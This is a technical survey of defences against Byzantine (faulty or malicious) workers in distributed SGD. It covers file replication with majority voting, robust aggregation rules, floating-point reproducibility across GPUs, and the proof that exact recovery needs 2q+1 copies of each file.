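# Replicating data files and taking majority votes to resist Byzantine gradient corruption in distributed SGD

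## Distributed training and the problem of false gradients

Distributed stochastic gradient descent (distributed SGD) trains a machine-learning model on many computers at once. One central machine, the parameter server, holds the model. The other machines, the workers, compute from the training data which way to adjust the model and send their results back. A worker with a defective chip, or one that an intruder controls, can return any numbers, however wrong, and if the server averages what it receives, a single such worker can ruin the model. One defence is to give every piece of data to several workers and have the server keep the answer that most of them return. How well this works depends on the number of copies, which workers share which data, and what the attackers know.

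### One step of training

A model is a vector w of d numbers, its parameters. For each sample i in a training set of n samples, a loss function ℓᵢ(w) measures how badly the model does on that sample. Training looks for a w that makes the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)]

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ(w) is the vector of the loss's d partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Going through all n samples before every step would be slow. Mini-batch SGD instead draws a random batch B of b samples for each step and updates the model from those alone:

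w ← w − (η/b) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), with the sum running over the samples i in B

The number η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Many machines can share the work because the update needs only a sum. In each training step described in *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020), the server draws the batch, splits it into f disjoint parts called files, and sends the files and the current w to K workers. For each file it receives, a worker adds up the gradients of the samples and returns the total, a vector of d numbers. The training is synchronous, meaning that the server waits for every worker to answer before it combines the vectors, updates w and starts again. In the plain version, f equals K, each worker has one file, and the server combines the vectors by averaging.

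### What one false gradient can do

A Byzantine worker, or attacker, may return any vector in place of the true gradient. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker can make the plain average of K workers' vectors equal any vector u. If the K − 1 honest vectors sum to s, the attacker returns Ku − s, and the average is then u.

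The attacker returns K·u − s.

The average is then (s + K·u − s)/K = u.

Suppose nine of ten workers are honest and all return 1 in some coordinate. An attacker who returns −19 changes the average to −1, so the model moves the wrong way along that coordinate. Weighting the workers differently does not help, because the attacker can do the same to any weighted sum in which its weight is not zero, and the server cannot set that weight to zero without already knowing which worker is bad. An attacker who cannot see the honest vectors cannot make the sum exactly equal a vector of its choice, but it can still dominate the sum by sending a large enough vector.

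False gradients can arise without an attack. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, list faulty communication, numerical errors and crashed devices among the causes, and software bugs can also produce them. Another cause is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error signal. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), it can result from ageing components and manufacturing defects, and it can escape the error-correcting codes meant to catch it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes to it 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions from graphics processors during the training of Meta's language model Llama 3. The paper also cites weekly or biweekly reports of it from the training of Google's Gemini.

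A figure for interruptions excludes undetected corruption, which may be worse. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes damage that shows up only later, as a sudden jump in the loss, or never shows up but leaves a worse model. The size of an error is a poor predictor of its harm, since some large deviations fade as training continues while others bias later updates. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) deals with permanent defects, which can keep perturbing gradients for as long as the chip is in use.

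Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022) point out in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* that many training jobs run on rented cloud machines whose security the job's owner cannot guarantee. An attacker could capture some of these machines. Baruch and colleagues add that controlling a machine's connection to the server is as effective as controlling the machine itself.

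The Byzantine model covers all these cases by pessimistically assuming that q workers can send any vectors. A defence that withstands this also withstands q broken chips, so the designer does not have to predict how the chips will break. But the assumption makes the designer's task harder, because the defence must also withstand coordination among workers, which broken chips do not show.

### What attackers can do

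Two papers can both claim Byzantine resilience but assume quite different attackers, so their numbers mean little until the reader knows what each paper allows the attacker to do.

The attackers' most basic power is their number. At most q of the K workers are attackers, and in nearly all of this literature q is assumed to be less than K/2.

The q bad workers may be determined by chance, as with hardware faults, or chosen by an adversary to do the most harm. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that this makes no difference when every worker has its own file, because any q workers can do the same damage. It matters with replication, because attackers can outvote the honest workers on a file only if they hold most of its copies. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy say that DRACO, an early replication scheme, faces only a random set of attackers. But in *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) require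 the correct result for every possible set of attackers, and assume that those attackers have unlimited computing power, the whole data set and knowledge of the defence.

Attackers may be the same machines throughout a run or different ones at each step. If they change at each step, a record of which machines attacked in the previous step is of little use to the server. Konstantinidis and colleagues also study an intermediate case in which a random set of attackers stays the same for a number of steps before a new random set replaces it.

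Attackers may also collude. Workers that fail independently tend to return unrelated wrong values, but colluding workers can all return the same one and so look like honest workers confirming each other. In one setting that Konstantinidis and colleagues test, the attackers falsify a file's gradient only when they are a majority of the workers assigned to it. They answer truthfully on all other files, which leaves fewer disagreements for the server to detect.

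Finally, adversaries differ in whether they know the assignment (the rule that determines which workers receive which files) and whether they know how the server combines answers. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy designed ByzShield against an adversary with the full set of powers, which knows the assignment, picks any q workers afresh at each step and coordinates them. A guarantee against that adversary also holds against all weaker ones.

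All of this concerns which workers cheat and when. Experiments must also settle what vector they send, and since nobody can try every vector, researchers reuse a few:

- The reversed gradient is −c·g, the true gradient g turned round and multiplied by some positive number c.
- The constant attack sends a vector whose entries all equal one fixed number.
- "A little is enough" (ALIE), which Baruch and colleagues introduced, shifts each coordinate away from the honest mean by so little that the result lies within the ordinary spread of honest gradients.
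- Inner-product manipulation, from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, tries to make the inner product of the server's result and the true gradient negative, so that the step raises the loss even if the two vectors lie close together.

In 2022, Konstantinidis and colleagues considered ALIE the most sophisticated attack in the deep learning literature. Good accuracy under these four attacks is still weaker evidence of robustness than a proof that covers every possible vector.

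### Two families of defence

Robust aggregation still assigns one file to each worker, but it replaces the average of their gradients with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of workers. The table lists the rules that recur in work on replication.

| Rule | What the server computes from K vectors | Attackers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | In each of the d coordinates, the median of the K values | q < K/2 |
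| Geometric median | The vector whose distances to the K received vectors have the smallest sum | q < K/2 |
| Multi-Krum | The average of the m vectors with the lowest scores, a vector's score being the sum of its squared distances to its K − q − 2 nearest neighbours | K ≥ 2q + 3 |
| Bulyan | A selection of K − 2q vectors by repeated use of a rule such as Krum, then in each coordinate the average of the K − 4q selected values nearest the median | K ≥ 4q + 3 |

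Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which is Multi-Krum with m = 1, in the same paper that ruled out averaging. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) applied the geometric median to averages over groups of gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to address a weakness of Krum. In a vector with very many coordinates, a ruinous change to one of them hardly alters the distances that Krum measures. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust came only in 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning* by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, and it covers a version with a slightly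 different count of neighbours.

These rules all keep the server's result near the average of the honest vectors, but how near is limited by how much the honest vectors differ from one another. They differ even without an attack because each comes from different samples. Bareilles and colleagues show that for any robust rule there are inputs on which the squared error is at least about q/(K − 2q) times the variance of the honest vectors. For 15 workers and 3 attackers, that is a third of the variance. A result near the honest average can still have the wrong sign. In a one-dimensional example from Xie and colleagues, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1.

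Bareilles and colleagues set aside, as of little interest, the case in which all the honest vectors are equal. The honest vectors then form a majority, and any reasonable rule returns their common value. Replication creates this case on purpose. If r workers receive the same file and the same w, the honest ones should return the same vector, so the server can look for the value that most copies share instead of judging which vectors seem plausible. The number of copies, r, is called the replication factor. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy give an example with K = 6 workers, f = 4 files and r = 3, so each worker's load is l = fr/K = 2 files.

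Replicating files takes extra computation, and the choice between robust rules and redundancy depends largely on how much of it is acceptable. According to Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, robust rules alone leave an error that does not vanish when the data differ between files, while redundant computation can bring the error to zero but burdens the workers heavily. Several schemes combine the two by taking a vote on each file and then a median over the winning gradients.

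### Where the idea comes from

Voting among copies is much older than machine learning. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) proposed feeding the same input to several identical machines and accepting the majority's result. If each of three machines errs independently with probability p and the component that counts the votes never errs, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. Von Neumann's vote-counting components could also fail, and he found that the method cannot keep errors under control if those components fail one time in six or more. The formula assumes independent errors, so it does not apply when two of the three machines collude to return the same wrong result.

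Computer science took up that kind of failure in 1982 with *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the paper, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who may do anything. Lamport used a story because he had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers problem received for its story, and he concluded that this was the best way to draw attention to the new problem.

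Blanchard and colleagues rejected replication for distributed SGD in 2017. They argued that making every machine process the same data would "defeat the entire purpose of distributing the work". This objection holds when each gradient is computed on all K machines. Chen and colleagues answered it a year later with DRACO, which they present as an application of von Neumann's ideas. DRACO computes each gradient r times, where r depends on the number of attackers rather than the size of the cluster.

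### What replication assumes

The generals have no commander whom all of them can trust. A traitor can therefore send "attack" to one and "retreat" to another, and Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Work on replicated gradients avoids this problem by assuming an honest server. Every worker reports only to that server, so no worker can send conflicting messages to different recipients, and an honest majority among the copies of a file is enough. However, a corrupt server could change the model arbitrarily. Blanchard and colleagues, who also assume an honest server, suggest running it as several synchronised copies to remove the single point of failure.

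The server must also own the data and be free to send any file to any worker. It could in principle compute every gradient itself, but that would take far too long, so it uses workers. This second assumption rules out ordinary federated learning, in which the data stay on the participants' own devices, often phones, for privacy. If only one phone holds a set of photographs, no other worker can compute the gradient on them, so the server cannot check the phone's result against another. Konstantinidis and colleagues state that their methods do not apply there. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which cites Google's federated learning as a motivating case, leaves each machine with its own share of the samples and uses a robust aggregation rule instead.

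## The vote on each file and when it fails

In the scheme of Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, a training step begins as usual, except that the server sends each file to the r workers assigned to it. An honest worker returns the total gradient for each of its l files, while an attacker returns l vectors of its choice. For each file, the server takes a vote among the r vectors it receives. It then combines the f winning vectors into one and updates w.

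The server receives fr = Kl vectors in total. It can compare two vectors only if they are for the same samples, so a worker with several files must return a separate vector for each, which takes more messages. If the winning vector for every file is that file's true gradient, the server can add the winners and divide by b to get exactly the gradient it would have had with no attackers.

Published schemes define the winner differently. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy take the value that appears most often among the r copies. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) requires a strict majority of at least r′ = (r+1)/2 equal copies. If no value has that many, the server uses the zero vector as the file's gradient.

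### How many attackers it takes

Suppose r is odd and all honest workers with a given file return exactly the same vector g. If at most r′ − 1 of the file's r workers are attackers, then at least r − (r′ − 1) = r′ of the copies equal g. No false value can get that many votes, even if all the attackers send the same one, so the true gradient g wins under both rules. To distort a file, attackers must hold at least r′ of its copies, which is two for r = 3 and three for r = 5.

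This proof holds whatever the attackers know and however they choose their vectors, so Chen and colleagues can allow them unlimited computing power. It also holds for any number of parameters and any amount of variation in gradients between files, whereas such variation limits the accuracy of robust aggregation rules.

To corrupt the vote on a file, attackers must hold at least r′ of its r copies, and enough of them must send the same false value. Suppose a of the file's r workers are attackers, with a ≥ r′, so the true gradient gets r − a votes. Under the most-frequent rule, a false value is sure to win if more than r − a attackers send it and no other false value gets as many votes. Under the strict-majority rule, it always needs r′ votes. If a = r′, both rules require all the attackers to send the same vector. The table gives the outcomes for r = 5.

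| Attackers among the 5 workers | What they send | Most frequent value | Strict majority, else zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anything | True gradient | True gradient |
| 3 | Three different values | True gradient, by 2 votes to 1 | Zero |
| 3 | Two equal values and one other | Tie, 2 votes each | Zero |
| 3 | The same value | False value | False value |
| 4 | Two equal values and two others | False value, by 2 votes to 1 | Zero |
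| 4 | Four different values | Five-way tie | Zero |

When a file has five copies and three attackers send different vectors, the most-frequent rule still picks the gradient sent by the two honest workers, but under the strict rule the attackers keep the server from getting the file's gradient. Because independent hardware faults rarely agree, the most-frequent rule can often recover the true gradient even when most of a file's workers are faulty. The strict rule does better when attackers hold four of the five copies but only two of them coordinate, since the server then gets a zero instead of a vector the attackers designed. Against attackers who all coordinate, the rules are equally weak. They also hardly differ at r = 3, which Konstantinidis and colleagues describe as a typical value in this literature, because with three copies the outcomes can differ only if all three vectors are different.

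A zero is still a false gradient unless the true one is zero. If the server averages the winning gradients, the file's samples drop out of the update and the step shrinks accordingly. This damage is mild, but in their guarantees, both Rajput and colleagues and Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy count a file as lost once attackers hold most of its copies, whatever the attackers send.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy require r to be odd so that the server need not break ties. An odd r prevents ties when workers return only two distinct values for a file, but as the table shows, ties are still possible with three or more. These ties occur only when honest workers are a minority on the file, so they do not weaken the guarantee. The server still needs a rule for breaking them, and choosing at random is safer than taking the vector that arrived first, because attackers could deliberately answer quickly.

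### Counting the votes

Each vector may have millions of entries, so comparing vectors is the server's main computation in a vote. Comparing every pair takes r(r−1)/2 comparisons per file. Chen and colleagues avoid this quadratic growth with MJRTY, an algorithm that Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore published in 1991.

The server goes through the copies one at a time and stores only a candidate and a counter. When the counter is zero, the next copy becomes the candidate and the counter goes to 1. Otherwise, the server compares the next copy with the candidate, then adds 1 to the counter if they are equal or subtracts 1 if they are not. Each subtraction cancels one vote for the candidate against one vote for another value. If one value has more than half of the votes, there are too few other votes to cancel all of its votes, so it must be the candidate at the end.

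If no value has a majority, MJRTY's final candidate may not even be the most common value. Suppose that five copies arrive in the order g, g, x, y, z. The counter goes to 1, 2, 1 and 0, and then z becomes the candidate, although it has only one vote and g has two. The server can detect the lack of a majority by counting the copies that equal the candidate in a second pass. Under the strict-majority rule, it would then set the gradient to zero. The most-frequent rule requires a tally of every value, which MJRTY does not provide.

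The two passes together need at most 2(r − 1) comparisons. For r = 3 that is four, one more than comparing all the pairs, so the algorithm saves comparisons only with more copies. For r = 11, which Chen and colleagues need to withstand five attackers, it takes at most 20 comparisons, while comparing all the pairs takes 55. The total work grows in proportion to the number of vectors received, whereas the work for the Krum and Bulyan rules grows with the square of the number of workers.

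### An example with six workers

The r′ condition concerns one file at a time. How many files a set of attackers can distort depends on which files they share. Take K = 6 workers, f = 4 files and r = 3 copies, so that each worker has l = 2 files and two attackers are enough to win a vote. The assignment is:

- File A goes to workers 1, 2 and 4.
- File B goes to workers 1, 3 and 5.
- File C goes to workers 2, 3 and 6.
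- File D goes to workers 4, 5 and 6.

The next table shows what four sets of attackers can do if they agree on what to send.

| Attackers | Copies they hold of A, B, C, D | Files they distort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | A |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | A |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | A, B and C |

If workers 1 and 6 are the attackers, they can't distort any file, because they have none in common and an honest majority outvotes each of them. Workers 1 and 2 both hold file A, so together they can distort it. Adding worker 4 to that pair distorts no more files, because it holds the third copy of A and shares no other file with either of them. Adding worker 3 instead raises the number of distorted files from one to three, because it shares B with worker 1 and C with worker 2.

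Of the 15 possible pairs of attackers, 12 distort one file and three distort none. Of the 20 possible triples, four distort one file, 12 distort two and four distort three. Three attackers chosen at random therefore distort two files on average, while an adversary who knows the assignment can always get three. (Three out of six is half of the workers, slightly more than the usual assumption of q < K/2 allows.)

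### The most that q attackers can distort

The attackers hold ql copies between them and must spend at least r′ copies on each file they distort. They can therefore distort at most ql/r′ files. Dividing by f and substituting l = fr/K gives a limit on the distortion fraction:

distorted files / f ≤ ql / (r′f) = (q/K) · r/r′ = (q/K) · 2r/(r+1)

Voting can do worse than no replication, because attackers need only a bare majority of a file's copies to control its result, and the vote then discards the honest minority's correct answers. Without replication, each worker has its own file, so q attackers distort a fraction q/K of the files. Voting can multiply this fraction by as much as 2r/(r+1), which is 1.5 for r = 3, about 1.67 for r = 5, and approaches 2 as r grows. In the six-worker example, attackers 1, 2 and 3 reach this limit. They hold two copies of each of three files, so they distort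 75% of the files, compared with 50% without replication.

Replication can increase the share of distorted files in larger clusters too. For one assignment with 15 workers and r = 3, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tried every possible set of six attackers and found that the worst set distorts 48% of the files, compared with 40% without replication.

The limit is far too pessimistic when there are few attackers. One attacker can't distort anything if r is 3 or more, yet the formula allows it l/r′ files. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy obtain a sharper limit by also counting copies that attackers hold of files they fail to distort. Let N be the number of different files that the attackers hold, and let c be the number they distort. Each distorted file accounts for at least r′ of their copies, and each of the other N − c files accounts for at least one. Hence:

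c·r′ + (N − c) ≤ ql, which gives c ≤ (ql − N) / (r′ − 1)

Workers 1 and 6 hold four copies of four different files, so this limit is (4 − 4)/1 = 0. Workers 1 and 2 hold four copies of three different files, so the limit is 1. In both cases, the limit equals the number of files the workers can distort. For workers 1, 2 and 4 the limit is 2, although they distort only one file, because the inequality doesn't account for their third copy of A, which they don't need to win the vote. The limit falls as N grows, so one way to design an assignment is to make any q workers hold many different files between them.

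### When honest copies differ

The analysis so far assumes that honest workers return exactly the same vector for the same file. On real machines, two correct computations of one gradient can differ in their last digits, and a vote that tests for exact equality then counts them as votes for different vectors.

Suppose that r = 5 and the three honest copies of a file all differ slightly. Under the most-frequent rule, two attackers who send the same false vector then win by two votes to one, although honest workers outnumber them. Adding copies doesn't help, because even with 101 copies, two colluding attackers would beat 99 honest workers whose answers all differed. Under the strict-majority rule, training would fail even without an attack. No value would have a majority on any file, so every gradient would be zero and the model would never change.

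Partial disagreement among honest workers can make the vote fail. Suppose seven workers have a file, and two of the four honest ones use one model of graphics processor (GPU) while the other two use another. If the two GPU models produce different gradients, the honest vote splits two and two, and the three attackers can win by all returning the same false gradient.

Rounding causes the problem. Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, and computing a gradient involves very long sums.

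A GPU splits such a sum among many processing units and combines the partial results. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the order of addition can change. Some routines add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on timing and can differ between two runs on the same machine. The software also often chooses among several routines for the same operation, which may add in different orders. It chooses partly by measuring which is fastest, so two workers with identical hardware could run different routines.

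Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware. A deterministic mode, which most machine-learning frameworks offer, provides only the first. Yang and Deng (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, likewise point out that two deterministic implementations of the same GPU routine can differ bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues list several causes besides the order of addition:

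- Some processors compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again.
- Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.
- Random-number generators on different platforms produce different sequences from the same starting seed.

The last of these can cause differences much larger than rounding errors. Image training often crops or flips each picture at random, as Rajput and colleagues did in their experiments. If workers assigned the same file draw different crops, they compute gradients on different pictures, and the results will not match even approximately.

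Whether honest copies of a gradient match exactly depends on the hardware. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained on CPUs and made sure that honest copies were equal. In later experiments, Konstantinidis and colleagues again found that gradients from CPUs always matched exactly. Gradients from two GPUs did not, but the errors were always below 10⁻⁶.

### Accepting copies that nearly match

The obvious remedy is to count two vectors as equal if they are close enough. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggested grouping the returned gradients into clusters and letting the clusters compete. For their GPU experiments, Konstantinidis and colleagues treated vectors a and b as equal if

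‖a − b‖ / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖) ≤ 10⁻⁵

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. They programmed an alarm for any two honest gradients that failed this test, and it never went off. False gradients were easy to tell apart. Even those from ALIE, the attack that hides within the ordinary spread of honest gradients, differed from the true ones by at least five orders of magnitude more than rounding did. ALIE imitates the variation between files, which is huge compared with the variation between copies of one file. (Konstantinidis and colleagues give 1 to 100 as the typical range of the ratio for distorted gradients. The upper figure must be a mistake or refer to another measure, since this ratio can never exceed 2.)

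Unlike equality, closeness is not transitive. Vector a may be close to b, and b to c, even though a and c are too far apart. If the server builds clusters by linking neighbours, attackers can send a chain of vectors, each slightly further from the truth, and the server may pick the last one. The server can prevent this by accepting a vector only if it is within the tolerance of at least r′ − 1 of the other copies. The accepted vector and its neighbours then number at least r′, so if attackers hold fewer than r′ copies, at least one member of this set is honest. The accepted vector is therefore within the tolerance of an honest copy. Honest copies always pass the test if the tolerance is larger than their rounding differences.

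This restores the r′ condition approximately. With a tolerance, however, a lone attacker on a file, who would achieve nothing under exact equality, can send the true gradient plus a small shift, which enters the update if the server passes on that copy. The shift can be at most 10⁻⁵ of the gradient's length, far less than the random variation between batches, but the attacker can push in the same direction at every step, while random variation tends to cancel out.

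The attacker can also concentrate the whole shift in one parameter, which matters more in larger models. In a gradient with d entries, the typical size of one entry (its root mean square) is the gradient's length divided by √d. For ResNet-18, the image classifier in several of these experiments, d is about 11 million, so a shift of 10⁻⁵ of the length is about 3% of a typical entry, which is almost harmless. For a large language model with 10 billion parameters, the same shift is 100% of a typical entry, enough to cancel or double it. Comparing entries one by one would avoid the problem, but then the server would need a sensible tolerance for entries near zero, where rounding errors can be large in relative terms.

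Low-precision arithmetic makes the tolerance harder to choose. Rhyner and colleagues study MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about four bits to save time and memory. When they divided a language model among four GPUs instead of two, which changes the order of additions, 18 times as many output tokens changed with MXFP4 as with a common 16-bit format. A tolerance based on 32-bit training may be too tight for such a system, and a wider one gives attackers more room. Engineers who test GPU routines have a similar problem. Rhyner and colleagues say these engineers must allow for rounding when they compare a routine with a reference version, and that their tolerances could let many incorrect routines pass.

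If the server only needs a usable gradient for each file, it can avoid tolerances by taking the median of the r copies in each coordinate. When attackers hold fewer than r′ copies, at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one lies at or above it, so the result stays within the range of the honest rounding errors. But the median doesn't show which workers disagreed, so identifying attackers still requires a test of equality.

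### Making honest copies identical

The alternative is to prevent the differences. This is easiest when all workers have the same hardware and software, because the server can then require the same deterministic routines everywhere. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% overhead for the deterministic mode of the training library Megatron Core, which gives identical bits for repeated runs in the same configuration. Replication suits this approach because all workers with a file perform the same computation and can divide it up in the same way. The server must also fix which routines the workers use, or restrict the choice to routines that give identical bits. Yang and Deng built a tool that can decide whether two compiled GPU routines always produce the same bits, and they use it to limit the automatic search for fast routines to equivalent ones.

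Workers with different hardware need further measures to get identical results. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that, on all devices, performs every sum in one fixed order, rounds multiplication and addition separately, and replaces tiny numbers with zero because Apple's GPUs do so. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a device divides the work. They used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. Anyone can repeat a single step of the training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check that the result is identical. Rhyner and colleagues put the running time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training.

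Their own method is faster because it doesn't prescribe an order. Numbers in the 4-bit format have very few digits, so their products are whole-number multiples of some small unit. GPUs normally add these products in a 32-bit format, which can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If the absolute values of all the products in a sum add up to less than 2²⁴ units, and the numbers stay within the format's range, no partial sum needs rounding, so every order gives the same bits. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the outputs of matrix multiplications. CertiSum checks a condition of this kind during training and uses slower, exact routines where the check fails or would rarely succeed.

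Rhyner and colleagues obtained identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs over 200 training steps. On three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this exactness made training steps with larger inputs take 12% to 61% longer than the same 4-bit training without it. So by late 2026, exact voting among workers with GPUs from different manufacturers was feasible for at least one format, and it added much less overhead than the replication itself.

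### Agreement on a wrong answer

A majority vote is evidence that a gradient is correct only if workers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If all workers run the same software and it contains a bug, they may all return the same wrong gradient, which the server then accepts. A design flaw in a chip they all use can have the same effect. Using chips from several manufacturers reduces the risk from chip flaws, but it also splits the votes of honest workers unless their results are reproducible across hardware.

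When faults affect one machine at a time, exact comparison detects silent data corruption even if it changes only one bit of the returned gradient. A vote with a tolerance misses any corruption smaller than the tolerance. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* notes that such faults can look like harmless numerical noise. However, in the experiments of *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the model's parameters drifted away from the correct ones even though the pretraining loss stayed similar to that on healthy machines.

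Engineers already use exact comparison to find faults in ordinary training. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bitwise alignment to debug production language-model training, where bugs and hardware glitches may surface long after they occur. They argue that the usual comparisons of loss and gradient size between two runs are too noisy to show where the runs diverged.

Accidental faults alone hardly justify computing every gradient three times. *TrainSDC* describes a protection that takes less computation by targeting the places where faults do harm. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, faults in one part of the attention mechanism caused lasting deviations, so the method recomputes that part. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the harm depended mostly on the magnitude of the numbers, so the method rescales gradients accordingly. These measures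 and a monitor for abnormal growth in the signal between layers added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time on two small language models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes recomputing the latest training step whenever an update looks suspicious, which worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Neither method can replace voting when workers may be malicious, because an attacker who controls a machine can skip the checks or return the same false gradient a second time.

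## Enough copies to recover the exact gradient

If there are at most q attackers, the server can make every vote safe by giving each file to 2q + 1 workers. A majority is then r′ = q + 1 copies, so even if all the attackers hold the same file, they are one copy short. DRACO uses this many copies, and Chen and colleagues proved that fewer are not enough, whatever the workers send and however the server combines it, as long as the server computes no gradients itself.

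### What exact recovery means

Write g₁, …, g_f for the true gradients of the files, and zⱼ for the vector that worker j sends if it is honest. An attacker sends zⱼ + eⱼ instead, where the error eⱼ can be any vector. The server applies some function D, the decoder, to the K vectors it receives. A scheme achieves exact recovery against q attackers if

D(z₁ + e₁, …, z_K + e_K) = g₁ + … + g_f

whenever at most q of the errors are non-zero. This definition doesn't mention voting. A worker with several files may send the sum of their gradients or some other combination, and the server may process the vectors in any way it likes.

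If the server recovers the exact gradient, any theorem about training without attackers, such as a bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, also holds for training under attack. Suppose two training runs start from the same w and draw the same batches, but only one has q attackers. Both servers obtain the same gradient in the first step, so both runs start the second step from the same w, and the same is true of every later step. Chen and colleagues point out that this applies to any algorithm that needs only a sum over the samples, including accelerated variants of gradient descent.

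Robust aggregation rules don't have this property, because they change the update. Each combination of rule and training algorithm needs its own proof, often under restrictive assumptions such as convexity. A convex loss can't have separate valleys, and neural network losses generally aren't convex.

However, exact recovery guarantees only the same result as training without attackers. It does not correct problems caused by a badly chosen learning rate or false labels in the training data.

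### Why 2q copies are too few

Suppose that some file has only 2q copies. Split the workers that hold it into a left half and a right half, with q workers each, and let g and h be two different vectors. Now compare two situations:

- The file's true gradient is g, and the right half are attackers. They send exactly what honest workers would send if the gradient were h.
- The file's true gradient is h, and the left half are attackers. They send exactly what honest workers would send if the gradient were g.

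In both situations, the left half sends messages that fit g and the right half sends messages that fit h. The other workers don't have the file, so their messages are the same too. The server therefore receives identical data and computes the same result. But the correct totals differ by g − h, so the result must be wrong in at least one situation.

If the file has fewer than 2q copies, the same argument works with smaller halves, so exact recovery requires at least 2q + 1 copies of every file. Encoding the messages differently doesn't lower this number, because the argument holds for any messages. Choosing at random between the two answers doesn't help either, because the server would still be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the situations.

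The argument assumes that the server does not have the correct gradient. Only one gradient is correct for a given file and a given w, so a server that computed it could tell which half of the workers had sent a wrong one. Later schemes use this to manage with as few as q + 1 copies. In *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023) and *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024), the server exchanges further messages with the workers and computes a few gradients itself.

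### Groups of 2q + 1 workers

The group assignment is the simplest way to reach the bound. The server splits the workers into K/r groups of r = 2q + 1 and gives all members of a group the same file, so there are f = K/r files and each worker's load is l = 1. Each worker returns one vector. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the K/r winning vectors. Every winning vector is a true gradient, so the sum is exact.

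Chen and colleagues describe the assignment with a matrix. They divide the batch into K parts, as in training without replication. The matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each part, with a 1 where the worker receives the part. For K = 6 and r = 3, it is:

```
1 1 1 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
```

The ones form square blocks along the diagonal, with one block for each group. Parts 1, 2 and 3 always go to the same workers, who add up the three gradients before sending them, so the three parts amount to a single file. (Chen and colleagues write of r groups in their text, but their matrix has K/r groups of r workers.)

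The same matrix appears in earlier work on slow workers, such as *Approximate Gradient Coding via Sparse Random Graphs* (2017), where it is called a fractional repetition code. Tolerating q slow workers requires only q + 1 copies of each file, because at least one copy arrives even if q workers never answer, and the server can use it. Tolerating q attackers requires 2q + 1 copies, because attackers do answer and the server doesn't know which workers they are, so it needs q more copies to outvote them.

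With a load of one file, each worker processes a fraction r/K of the batch instead of 1/K, because the files are r times as large as they would be without replication. The table shows the effect for 15 workers.

| Attackers q | Copies r | Groups | Share of the batch each worker computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 1/15 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 7 | 2, with one worker left over | 1/2 |
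| 7 | 15 | 1 | All of it |

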